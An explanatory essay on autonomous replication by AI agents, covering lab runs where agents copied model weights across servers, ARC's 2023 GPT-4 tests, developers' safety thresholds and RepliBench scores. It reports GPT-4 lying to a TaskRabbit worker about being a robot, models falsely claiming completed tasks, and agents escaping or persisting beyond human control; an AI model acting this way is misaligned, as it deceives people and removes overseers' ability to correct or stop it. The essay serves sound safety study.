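# Autonomous replication by AI agents, and whether it is the first critical test of alignment

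## What autonomous replication is and why it is proposed as a threshold

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to copy itself to other computers and keep those copies running without human help. People who study AI risk single it out because once a program has spread to many places, there may no longer be anyone who can switch it off.

In a basic case of autonomous replication, an AI agent (a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps) gains access to a second machine from the server it runs on. It copies across the very large file of numbers that makes up the model, adds the software needed to run it as an agent, starts the copy and checks that it responds. It then passes its own instructions to the copy, which starts the same process on a third machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues,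 2026) describes such a run at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley. The run went through four machines on three continents from a single prompt, though the researchers had left the servers easy to enter.

A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A replica is a copy that works independently of the original, so a weights file sitting unused on a disk does not count.

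Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain these open-weight models. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which made the journey just described, are open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. An agent running on one of those models would have to get the weights out of its developer's control before it could copy them anywhere, a step researchers call self-exfiltration. An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't need this step. Air and colleagues report that in some runs the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it.

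### What counts as replication

Most researchers use "autonomous replication" to mean more than copying. In *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks* (2023), the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, grouped three abilities under the name autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA): acquiring resources, creating copies, and adapting to unfamiliar obstacles. Adaptation is included because each copy runs in a new environment, where the software may differ, a payment may fail or an administrator may close the account, and no person is on hand to fix the problem.

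*RepliBench*, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four abilities. An agent must obtain its weights, get itself running on new computers, obtain the money or computing power this requires, and persist, which means keeping access to the new machines and staying out of human control for an extended period. According to the institute, a model that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate in the wild, but passing them all does not show that a model can combine them.

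Other definitions have fewer requirements. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating if it deploys a complete, functional copy of its weights, code and running environment on other machines without supervision. The agent does not have to earn money or stay hidden. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the copy answered requests, and treated it as a stricter test for the copy to make further copies.

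So the statement that a model "self-replicated" may describe quite different achievements. An agent could satisfy the narrow definition in a laboratory, on hardware that somebody else pays for, but stop running outside it because it could not pay for its own. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described a large gap between limited demonstrations and robust persistence, and gave as one reason that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The Palisade run three months later does not close that gap, because its agents never had to rent anything, they faced no active defences, and the researchers ended the experiment after the third copy. In October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, although by then agents had broken out of the environments meant to hold them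 and into systems they were not authorised to access.

### Three kinds of replicator

Agents differ in what they take with them, and this settles what they depend on afterwards.

An agent that copies its own weights has the most data to move, but afterwards it needs only a machine to run on. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied was about 119 gigabytes and needed two high-end graphics processors, which cost roughly $5 to $8 an hour to rent; the smaller ones ran on a single processor at $1 to $2 an hour. The replica must pay for such a machine or occupy someone else's for as long as it runs. No provider of any other service can cut it off, so anyone who wants to stop it has to find the machine. Few internet-facing servers have suitable processors, and the researchers thought that finding ones an agent could both reach and get into was probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.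 They expected this obstacle to shrink as capable models get smaller and more such servers come into use.

An agent may instead install another model's weights. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could not access their own weights, so the Palisade team had them install Qwen. The original agent still depends on its developer, which can close the account at any time, but the copy needs only the hardware to run Qwen. It is doubtful that this counts as *self*-replication, because the harness and instructions carry over but the model changes, along with its abilities and possibly its aims. Opus 4.6 produced a working Qwen copy in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, while the largest Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time with its own weights in a somewhat different set-up. A strong agent may therefore produce a much weaker copy.

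The smallest replicator copies only its harness files and instructions, and rents a model from a provider. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, describes this kind of replication for agents built on OpenClaw, a free and widely used framework. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguishes one such agent from another, which is less than a millionth of the size of a large weights file. In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself. The agent uses her account at a hosting company to create a server, installs the public framework, copies its text files to it and starts a second instance while she sleeps.

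Keeping that second instance running requires a host, which may be free at the low end, continued access to somebody else's model, and eventually money, which the essay suggests could come from gig work, donations, cryptocurrency or fraud. Each dependency gives some company a chance to shut the agent down, but the agent can change providers. If it moves to an open-weight model on its own machine, it becomes the self-sufficient kind of replicator. The essay predicts that harness-only copies will cause trouble sooner than copied weights but do less damage, closer to that of computer viruses than to a threat to civilisation. This seems right while most capable models are controlled by companies that can refuse service, but less so as open-weight models improve.

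### Misuse, loss of control and the agent's own aims

"Malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades," the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said of the Palisade work, as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. An ordinary computer worm carries out the steps its author wrote, but an AI agent works out steps for itself. This makes it more adaptable for whoever releases it, and it also means the agent might spread without anyone having released it.

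AI policy usually treats those two possibilities separately, as misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm in which the AI does what a malicious or reckless person wants, while loss of control is harm in which the AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous replication among the properties that could lead to loss of control, and adds that it is also relevant to misuse. The technical work is the same whether a criminal gang ordered the replication or the agent arrived at it in the course of some other task. The agent has to get a machine, put a model on it, start the copy and keep it running.

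One case can also turn into the other. Someone who launches a replicating agent may be unable to recall the copies, after which the launcher can't control their behaviour either. The launcher need not be malicious. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a young entrepreneur who was promoting a project to create self-replicating agents and release them, apparently because he liked the idea.

The cases differ in where the goal comes from. If a person gave the order, that person's intentions are at least a first guide to what the copies will do, but if the agent started the process itself, the outcome depends on the agent's aims. Alignment therefore matters in the second case. Uuk and colleagues define an aligned system as one that pursues the objectives its developers intend. Even an agent with a mundane goal could have a reason to copy itself, because according to the thesis of instrumental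 convergence, staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any objective. The resulting harm could be small. The AI Security Institute puts a particularly malignant spam bot at the mild end of its range and costly cyberattacks further up.

Biological and cyber misuse differ from autonomous replication because they usually depend on a person who wants to cause harm. That person wants to make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, and the model supplies the skill they lack. Developers can therefore do a good deal by training models to refuse, screening customers and restricting access to the most dangerous abilities. These measures don't help when there is no malicious customer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly holds that other dangerous capabilities amplify existing risks, whereas replication lets a system operate beyond human oversight.

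Replication is only partly distinct from other dangerous capabilities. An agent with bad aims could also use biological knowledge, and an agent that spreads by breaking into servers is already using a cyber capability. What replication adds is that the agent can keep running without anyone's consent. As long as the developer can still withdraw the servers, the developer can repair a badly aligned agent.

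Another argument for treating the ability as a threshold concerns measurement. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, from the Alignment Research Center's team, warns that once a system is capable of ARA, it may become much harder to put bounds on what else it can do. Presumably this is because testers measure a system with the tools and computing power they have given it, and an agent that can obtain more of both is no longer limited to the test conditions. Reasoning of this kind led developers to include replication in their safety policies as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company commits to stronger safeguards.

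Not everyone accepts that replication is a danger in its own right. A commenter on the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* recalls that researchers introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracked other threats and was more concrete and easier to measure. The commenter adds that people later lost sight of the distinction between the benchmark and those threats. On that reading, the ability to replicate matters more as a sign that a model is broadly capable than because of the escape itself.

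### Capability and propensity

A system's capability to replicate, meaning whether it could if it tried, is separate from its propensity to try. The Palisade experiments measured capability, since the researchers told the agents what to do. Misuse depends mostly on capability, because a person supplies the instruction and can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing. Loss of control also requires a propensity to replicate when nobody has asked.

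Capability and propensity are hard to measure separately. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its first 124 runs, and Air and colleagues calculated its success rate from the rest. Researchers at the AI Security Institute saw models claim to have completed tasks on which they had taken no action. A model can therefore score poorly on a task it is able to do, and a good score under instructions does not show what the agent would do without them. As capability rises, safety depends more on propensity and on whether people can catch an attempt in time.

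### The first critical try

That dependence on an agent's motives is central to an older worry about a "first critical try". The best-known source of the phrase is *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It claims that alignment has to work the first time a system operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, because failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. The forum post *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* considers this one of the essay's two most serious claims. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* ties the idea to the first point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, so that people must rely on the systems' motives and no longer on their weakness. It stresses that before that point people can still catch failures and learn from them. Without the assumption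 of extinction, a first critical try is the first occasion on which an alignment failure could not be corrected afterwards.

Replication might be the first critical try because it could make a failure permanent long before any system was strong enough to overpower humanity. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* describes an approaching "point of no return". The opposing view is that the earliest rogue agents (those running without the knowledge or permission of anyone entitled to stop them) would be weak enough for people to find, remove and study. Whether early failures would be recoverable depends largely on how long such agents could keep running once loose and what they could do in that time.

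## The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and the thresholds written into company policies

Pre-release testing of leading models for replication dates back at least to GPT-4. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and now the non-profit METR. OpenAI was concerned about power-seeking. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the instrumental-convergence argument and cites evidence that existing models could already recognise power-seeking as useful. ARC Evals tested for one form of power-seeking, the ability to replicate and acquire resources without human help.

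In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the model made things up and that its complex plans often failed as it carried them out.

The tests became known mostly for one episode. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When the researchers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

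The researchers supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. *AI Finds A Way* uses ARC's technical report to establish this, correcting the frequent claim that the model decided by itself to hire a human. The model did produce the lie, so the episode is some evidence about deception but weak evidence about planning.

Two features of the tests limit what anyone can conclude from the reassuring result. ARC Evals tested the model without fine-tuning (extra training) for the tasks, and it tested early versions that were somewhat weaker than the one OpenAI sold. OpenAI acknowledged in the technical report that the final version had improvements relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier ones, such as a longer context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

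### The twelve tasks

ARC Evals had also tested Anthropic's Claude, and it published a first account of both efforts, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, on 17 March 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Megan Kinniment and colleagues, is the fuller study and introduced the term ARA.

The team built four simple agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude. In each one, a program sent the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the kinds of action it could take. The model chose an action, the program carried it out and reported the result, and the cycle repeated. A person watched each run and could step in.

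The researchers gave these agents twelve tasks, each covering part of what a replicating agent would have to do. One was to install GPT-J, an older open-weight model, on a rented server. This stood in for self-copying because the agents used GPT-4 and Claude over the internet and had no access to their weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that the ARC framework never required a model to take its weights out of the developer's control. The framework tested whether an agent could sustain itself once outside that control, but not whether it could get out.

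The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made progress on some harder ones. One weakness was web research. When asked to find people who had recently joined a company, systems of the time would pick long-standing employees or email addresses that no longer worked, because they did not check what they found. An agent that doesn't check its findings would have trouble with any obstacle it had to research.

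The comparison between versions of GPT-4 is perhaps the most useful result. *ARC Evals new report*, the team's summary of the study, reports that the released version completed three more tasks than the early one. OpenAI had described the extra training as making the model more helpful and less harmful. Nobody had trained it to replicate, but it got better at the skills involved in replication, as one might expect if those are mostly ordinary computer skills.

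Kinniment and colleagues concluded that casual users were highly unlikely to get these models close to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) without being able to fine-tune them, but did not think their tests could rule out ARA for the next generation. That left a practical problem for any developer that wanted to stop before its models became dangerous, because it would need to know at what point that would happen.

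### Wijk's case for a danger threshold

In his 2023 forum post *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, ARC Evals researcher Hjalmar Wijk tried to locate it. He presented the post as a rough attempt and as his own view, not the organisation's.

His argument starts from the prediction that AI systems may soon be able to earn money, for instance by freelancing or cybercrime, and spend it on computing power. They could then install more copies of themselves, work around obstacles, and either stay hidden or withstand fairly serious attempts to shut them down.

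The next premise is that nobody could confidently estimate an upper limit on the harm such a system might do. If it captured even a fraction of the outsourcing or cybercrime industry, it might control billions of dollars. It would lack human moral constraints and many of the weaknesses and incentives that hold human organisations back. It could also deliberately improve at whatever it was bad at, including designing biological weapons. A laboratory result showing that a model knows little about pathogens would therefore be less reassuring once the model could pay for its own development.

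An agent that earns less than its computers cost will stop when its starting money runs out, but one that earns more can pay for a second copy and give it roughly the same starting resources, and that copy can do the same. Wijk builds his definition of ARA around this ability to pay for copies. He imagines placing a system in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own weights and software, and a modest sum of money. The system meets the threshold if it can fund and create replicas from there and become plausibly resilient to opposition.

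No laboratory can test this directly. Researchers can't let a system accumulate billions of dollars to see whether it succeeds, or release it to see whether the police can catch it. Wijk therefore replaces the real question with an easier one, using four assumptions, each of which makes the threshold easier to reach:

- The system only has to go from one copy to a few, and the evaluator assumes that the process would scale.
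- It only has to be *plausibly* resilient to opposition. Being hard to detect, or being able to get computing power from several different kinds of source, would be enough.
- It only has to cope with moderate changes in the world, of the sort one might expect over a year, such as a website closing or banks tightening their checks a little.
- Where a realistic test would be unsafe or illegal, the evaluator assumes that circumstances favour the system.

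These assumptions provide the safety margin. A test that overestimates the difficulty of replication might pass a dangerous system as safe, and on Wijk's premises that mistake could be very hard to undo. Underestimating the difficulty would lead to a false alarm and a closer investigation.

Even this simplified evaluation is expensive and needs a lot of judgement, so he proposes lists of concrete tasks, at three levels of difficulty, that developers could use instead.

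| Level | Examples | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly necessary | Open email and cloud-computing accounts; install GPT-J; fix a small fault in a browsing tool | Little by itself, though repeated failure suggests the system is below the threshold |
| Borderline | Build a booking website for a client, a job worth about $2,000; run a model too large for one processor across eight; retrain a small model to handle longer texts | Even a few successes may call for a thorough investigation |
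| Beyond the threshold | Set up a data centre and run thousands of copies in it; found a company and raise $1 million; write a full web browser | The system has probably passed the threshold already |

A developer could then promise that no agent built on a model it trained would be able to do more than some fraction of the borderline tasks. Wijk gives 50% as an example but doesn't claim that the number is special. Such a promise is attractive because outsiders could check whether the developer kept it.

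The weakest part of the argument is its step from plausible resilience to actual resilience. Wijk admits that he knows little about how well authorities could respond, and says he is "mostly being extremely conservative". He also excludes large changes in society's defences, such as a requirement that every internet user prove they are human, or a general suspicion of bots. But the first serious outbreak of rogue agents might provoke such changes. A system could therefore meet the ARA threshold and still be caught. The threshold can still serve as an early warning, which is what he designed it for, but crossing it would not show that a failure had become permanent.

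### Anthropic's trigger becomes a checkpoint

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a set of voluntary commitments about dangerous models. The policy focused on catastrophic risks, meaning destruction directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help, particularly with evaluations of autonomous capabilities.

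The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, and Air and colleagues recount that the ability to replicate autonomously was one of the triggers for the stricter ASL-3. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

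*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* quotes Anthropic's interpretation of ARA, which concerns whether a model could make "meaningful progress" towards accumulating resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human intervention to stop it. This interpretation puts more weight on offensive skills than ARC's did. Because it requires only progress, it also seems to set the threshold below full replication, which is in the spirit of Wijk's margin.

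In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tests with others that it thought better measured whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It had not updated the policy to match, although one reading of the text required it to. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. That can make a model look less able than it is, but Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

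Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024 and replaced the ARA trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer follow automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted "some threshold" in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and had come to believe that replication at the levels it first considered did not call for ASL-3.

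This explanation is candid, but it covers only those first levels. It does not rule out that a more advanced form of replication would justify stronger safeguards. If the original threshold was too low, the natural remedy would have been to add a higher one, but the changelog records no such addition in 2024 or in the two 2025 revisions.

Anthropic did add a threshold for AI research and development. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of version 2.0, lists it as one of two key capability thresholds and describes it as concerning a model that can independently conduct complex AI research. The company reasoned that AI able to speed up AI development could bring unpredictable advances faster than anyone could evaluate them. This resembles Wijk's point about the difficulty of setting limits on a self-improving system. However, the new threshold applies to a model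 working inside its developer's laboratory, with no need to escape.

Version 2.0 also replaced the first policy's sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. The buffer was meant to ensure that evaluations would give warning before further scaling brought a model to a dangerous level. Anthropic found that its techniques could not support such confident predictions, and it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. The change probably reflected the state of the science honestly, but the buffer existed because the science was uncertain, so removing it took away some of the protection against that uncertainty.

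### Version 3.0 and the move from escape to sabotage

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no threshold for replication. Its table of dangerous capabilities has two entries on chemical and biological weapons, one on "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and one on automated research and development. The changelog calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for leaving replication out.

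Anthropic did explain the rewrite as a whole. Its earlier policies had committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. It now argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following those recommendations if other companies do not.

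That argument applies especially to replication. Air and colleagues later got open-weight models to copy themselves in the laboratory, so a pause at Anthropic would not have eliminated the ability. A pause could still have reduced the danger that a model stronger than any openly available one would escape, because that depends on how well the developer guards its own systems, whatever its competitors do.

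Anthropic's entry on sabotage comes closest to covering autonomous replication. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. In the near term, Anthropic is concerned with systems working inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. A note on the May 2025 revision had already explained that the threats behind the research threshold mostly involve sabotage from within and generally do not depend on anyone stealing weights.

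There is a good case for this change of emphasis. An agent inside its developer's systems already has excellent hardware that the developer pays for, so it doesn't need to rent a server or earn money, the steps that earlier agents found hardest. An agent trying to influence the future may do better to stay. The emphasis on sabotage is less helpful for agents running on models outside the major companies, or for an agent that leaves because someone is about to replace it.

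The replacement thresholds are also harder to check. A tester can see whether an agent's copy on a new server answers requests, but deciding whether a model could automate much of AI research takes far more judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Partly for that reason, it published a separate report on the model's capacity for sabotage. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, before Anthropic disclosed that summer's incidents. In that version the company revised the definition of the research threshold again and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The sabotage entry was by then called "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", and replication was still absent.

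### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and public rules

OpenAI continued to test for replication after GPT-4. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports tasks related to self-exfiltration, self-improvement and resource acquisition. One task was to load an open-weight model onto rented computers and make it available to other programs, and another was to do simple software engineering for fraud. There were also easier versions that gave hints or covered only part of the job. GPT-4o scored 0% on the replication tasks in 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps.

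Those zeros don't rule out progress, because a score for finishing a whole task gives no credit for completing parts of it. A model might improve steadily at each step but still score zero until it could do all of them, and then its score could climb quickly.

OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, in April 2025. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved replication from a "tracked" category, which can hold up a release, to a "research" category, which cannot. This left OpenAI with much the same approach Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, in which replication was something to study and a model capable of it faced no automatic consequence.

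Google DeepMind had also included replication evaluations in its safety framework by late 2024, according to a METR post that Longterm Wiki reproduces. According to the same post, 27 nations at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit agreed on thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards, and they named autonomous replication and adaptation among the relevant capabilities. Anthropic changed its own replication trigger into a checkpoint the same year.

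Company policies also affect legislation. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But a law can define dangerous capabilities in its own terms, including ones a company has dropped from its policy. Anthropic notes that it addresses specific thresholds set by laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The company may therefore still have legal obligations concerning replication, even though its voluntary policy omits it.

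### Whether the change was a retreat

The order of these changes invites the criticism that developers relaxed the threshold as models got closer to it. In 2023, agents could complete only the easiest ARC tasks, and replication was a trigger for ASL-3. In experiments by Air and colleagues, 6% of attempts by Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, ended in a working copy of an open-weight model. The share rose to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month that Anthropic removed replication from its policy altogether.

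The criticism is only partly fair. GPT-4o still scored zero in the year Anthropic dropped its automatic trigger. That is some evidence that leading models were not about to set off the trigger, though GPT-4o is another company's model. Copying a model onto a deliberately vulnerable server is much less than Wijk had in mind. Someone who thinks replication becomes dangerous only when an agent can support itself could accept the 81% result and still see no reason for ASL-3.

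The loss of the checkpoint is harder to defend. A checkpoint only requires a closer look when a model reaches a certain level, and it does not stop a release. A closer look is most useful when scores rise sharply, and it is a small burden compared with a pause.

A threshold that no longer gates a release still gives a company a reason to keep running the tests, and the results can show a trend that a single evaluation would miss. It also gives outside researchers a common target. Air and colleagues open their paper by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all identify self-replication as a key capability in loss-of-control scenarios. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the threats it has considered and the evidence on each. The reports could cover replication but don't have to, because the policy only requires them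 to cover the threats in the table.

The obligation to act on a test result is gone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated a commitment that covered training dangerous models as well as deploying them. Covering both matters more for replication than for most misuse, because an agent that might copy its own weights can try as soon as the developer uses it internally, before any customer has access. If the first successful escape could not be reversed, safeguards would have to be in place before that internal use began. A test result that only prompts further research does not ensure that they will be.

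## RepliBench and the measurement of separate skills

In April 2025, the month OpenAI downgraded replication in its Preparedness Framework, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a much larger set of tests for replication. Like the ARC tasks of 2023, RepliBench tests parts of the process, but AISI tried to cover all of them. It used a version of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a failure back to the events that could lead to it. AISI listed the abilities an agent would need in order to replicate, then divided each into smaller ones until they were small enough to test.

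RepliBench has 20 task families across four domains: obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto new computers and persisting there. The institute's summary gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in its text and 86 in a diagram caption.

### One task from each domain

A typical task in the resources domain is to open an account with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers. The institute simulated the email and text-message checks that new customers must pass. A harder family of tasks in the same domain simulates the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks and similar businesses use to confirm a person's identity. The agent has to submit a fabricated photograph of a person and a matching fake identity document.

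In the weights domain, the agent tries to get past security measures of varying strength and move a set of model weights to another server. As in the ARC tests, these weights stand in for the agent's own.

"Recursive replication" belongs to the third domain. The agent sets up copies across a network of machines, each with model weights and a program to run them as an agent. The testers then check whether a copy can do the same task.

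One persistence task in RepliBench is to build a command-and-control system, the software an operator uses to direct many machines at once. The agent follows a fixed specification, so it does not make the design decisions itself. The task measures whether the agent can build the system, not whether the system would survive attempts to find and remove it.

All of the tests run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The institute used imitations of payment processors and cloud providers where it could, and it also simulated the people whom agents ask for money. This keeps the tests safe and repeatable, but an agent that gets past an imitation provider might still fail with a real one.

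### The first results and what pass@10 measures

The institute tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on only 9 with the hardest variants. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks such results, lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, as the top scorer.

Models did well on tasks with clearly defined interfaces. They could navigate a provider's website, choose a machine of a suitable size and make cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but every model failed the identity check. Some of the fake documents were little more than simple drawings, and the institute expected better image generators to improve the results substantially. Models also struggled to get past the more realistic defences around model weights and to set up agents that would keep running.

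The 50% figure is a pass@10 score, a generous measure because it gives the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. An agent could therefore score 50% on the task while failing about fourteen of every fifteen attempts.

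Whether such an agent is dangerous depends on what happens when it fails. Ten more attempts would raise its chance of success to 75%, and thirty attempts in all would raise it to 87.5%. With enough time and no penalty for failure, even an agent with a poor success rate would almost certainly succeed eventually. Outside a laboratory, a failure often makes further attempts harder. A provider may close the account after the first odd request, and a clumsy attempt to remove weights may alert the people guarding them.

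Attempts by one model are also unlikely to be independent, since the same gap in its knowledge may make it fail every time. In the extreme case, an agent always solves half the tasks in a family and never solves the others. Its pass@10 score is again 50%, but its single-attempt success rate is also 50%, and retries add nothing. So a pass@10 score of 50% is compatible with any single-attempt rate between 6.7% and 50%. The score alone doesn't show whether an agent needs more attempts or lacks a necessary skill.

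### From 5% to 60%

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 families over a longer period. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two closed-weight models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures are average success rates over ten repeats of each task, a stricter measure than pass@10, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier "15 of 20".

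The true rise may have been steeper. AISI plotted each model by its original release date but sometimes tested a later version, which would tend to raise the older models' scores. But every task is a simplified version of what an agent would face in the real world, where AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed.

In the third quarter of 2025, the top scores that AISI recorded in each domain were 84% for obtaining computing power, 80% for obtaining weights, 70% for persistence and 46% for replicating onto new computers. AISI describes models as struggling with both persistence and replicating onto new computers, but the top scores alone show a clear weakness only in the second. The 46% is probably out of date, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a much higher success rate at that stage in the Palisade experiments of 2026, though in a different set-up.

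No RepliBench results appear to be public for any model released in 2026. AISI's blog, where it announces its work, listed none up to 26 October of that year. The institute may well have continued testing in private, since it shared its results mainly with government and AI companies until the trends report. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The 2025 scores are best read as a baseline that current models would probably beat.

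### From separate stages to a full chain

An agent can score well on each stage separately and still have a low chance of completing all of them. If it succeeds at each of four stages 70% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). That figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption, with 70% success at each stage | Chance of completing all four |
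|---|---|
| One try at each stage, independent failures | 24% |
| A second independent try at any stage that fails | 69% |
| One shared weakness causes all the failures | 70% |
| Failures spread so that every run includes at least one | 0% |

A second try lifts success at each stage from 70% to 91%, which raises success across all four stages to about 69%. A shared weakness also raises overall success, because the failures fall in the same runs. If, say, every failed run is one in which the agent mishandles a software error that would stop it at every stage, the other 70% of runs succeed throughout. The 0% in the last row shows that overall success can fall below the product of the stage rates, though it is a mathematical limit that no real agent is likely to reach.

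There is reason to expect an agent's success rate on the whole chain to be lower than the product of its success rates on the separate stages. In a separate test, the agent usually starts with a machine in good order, but in a chain it starts each stage with whatever it left behind at the last one, including unnoticed mistakes. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found this sort of gap in small models, which could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GPT-4o may be another case, since it has a score of 50% on TakeOverBench's list but scored zero on OpenAI's own replication tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

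Multiplying AISI's four top scores from 2025 gives about 22%. This isn't an estimate of how often any model could have replicated, because the four scores may belong to different models and the tasks were simplified. The calculation is more useful for showing how quickly the chance of completing all four stages could rise. If success at each stage rose from 70% to 90%, that chance would go from 24% to 66%. A developer who tracked each stage would anticipate this increase, which would seem sudden to one who tracked only the full chain.

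### What a failed test can establish

A model that lacks a necessary skill cannot replicate, but a model with every skill RepliBench tests may be unable to combine them or may need something the tests leave out. AISI acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

The failures are therefore the useful results for a developer who wants to argue that a model is safe. They can support an inability-based safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting because it can't cause the harm in question. This argument depends on two premises, and both are open to doubt.

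One premise is that the skill is necessary. The institute says its inference holds "under the model we are considering", which limits it to agents that replicate in roughly the way the benchmark's designers pictured. All seven models failed the identity check in 2025, but that result alone does not rule out replication by any of them, because an agent may not need to pass one. The Palisade agents, for example, broke into their machines instead of renting them. The weights tasks can likewise be irrelevant to an agent that runs on an open-weight model or copies only its harness.

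Failing one component therefore rules out only the routes that require it. To show that a model can't replicate, testers must show that it fails on every plausible route or lacks a skill that all the routes require. That shared skill is probably setting up a working agent on a new machine, which even a harness-only copy requires. Models scored lowest on this skill in 2025, so the case that they couldn't replicate was stronger then than the identity check alone would have made it. The case is weaker now that agents have completed this setup in the laboratory.

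The other premise is that a model that fails the test lacks the skill. Elicitation, or getting a model's best performance, takes work, and AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do. It often couldn't fine-tune them, gave them less computing power than they could have used, and didn't always build a harness suited to the task. In 2026 it reported that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable agents appear and how fast the leading models seem to improve.

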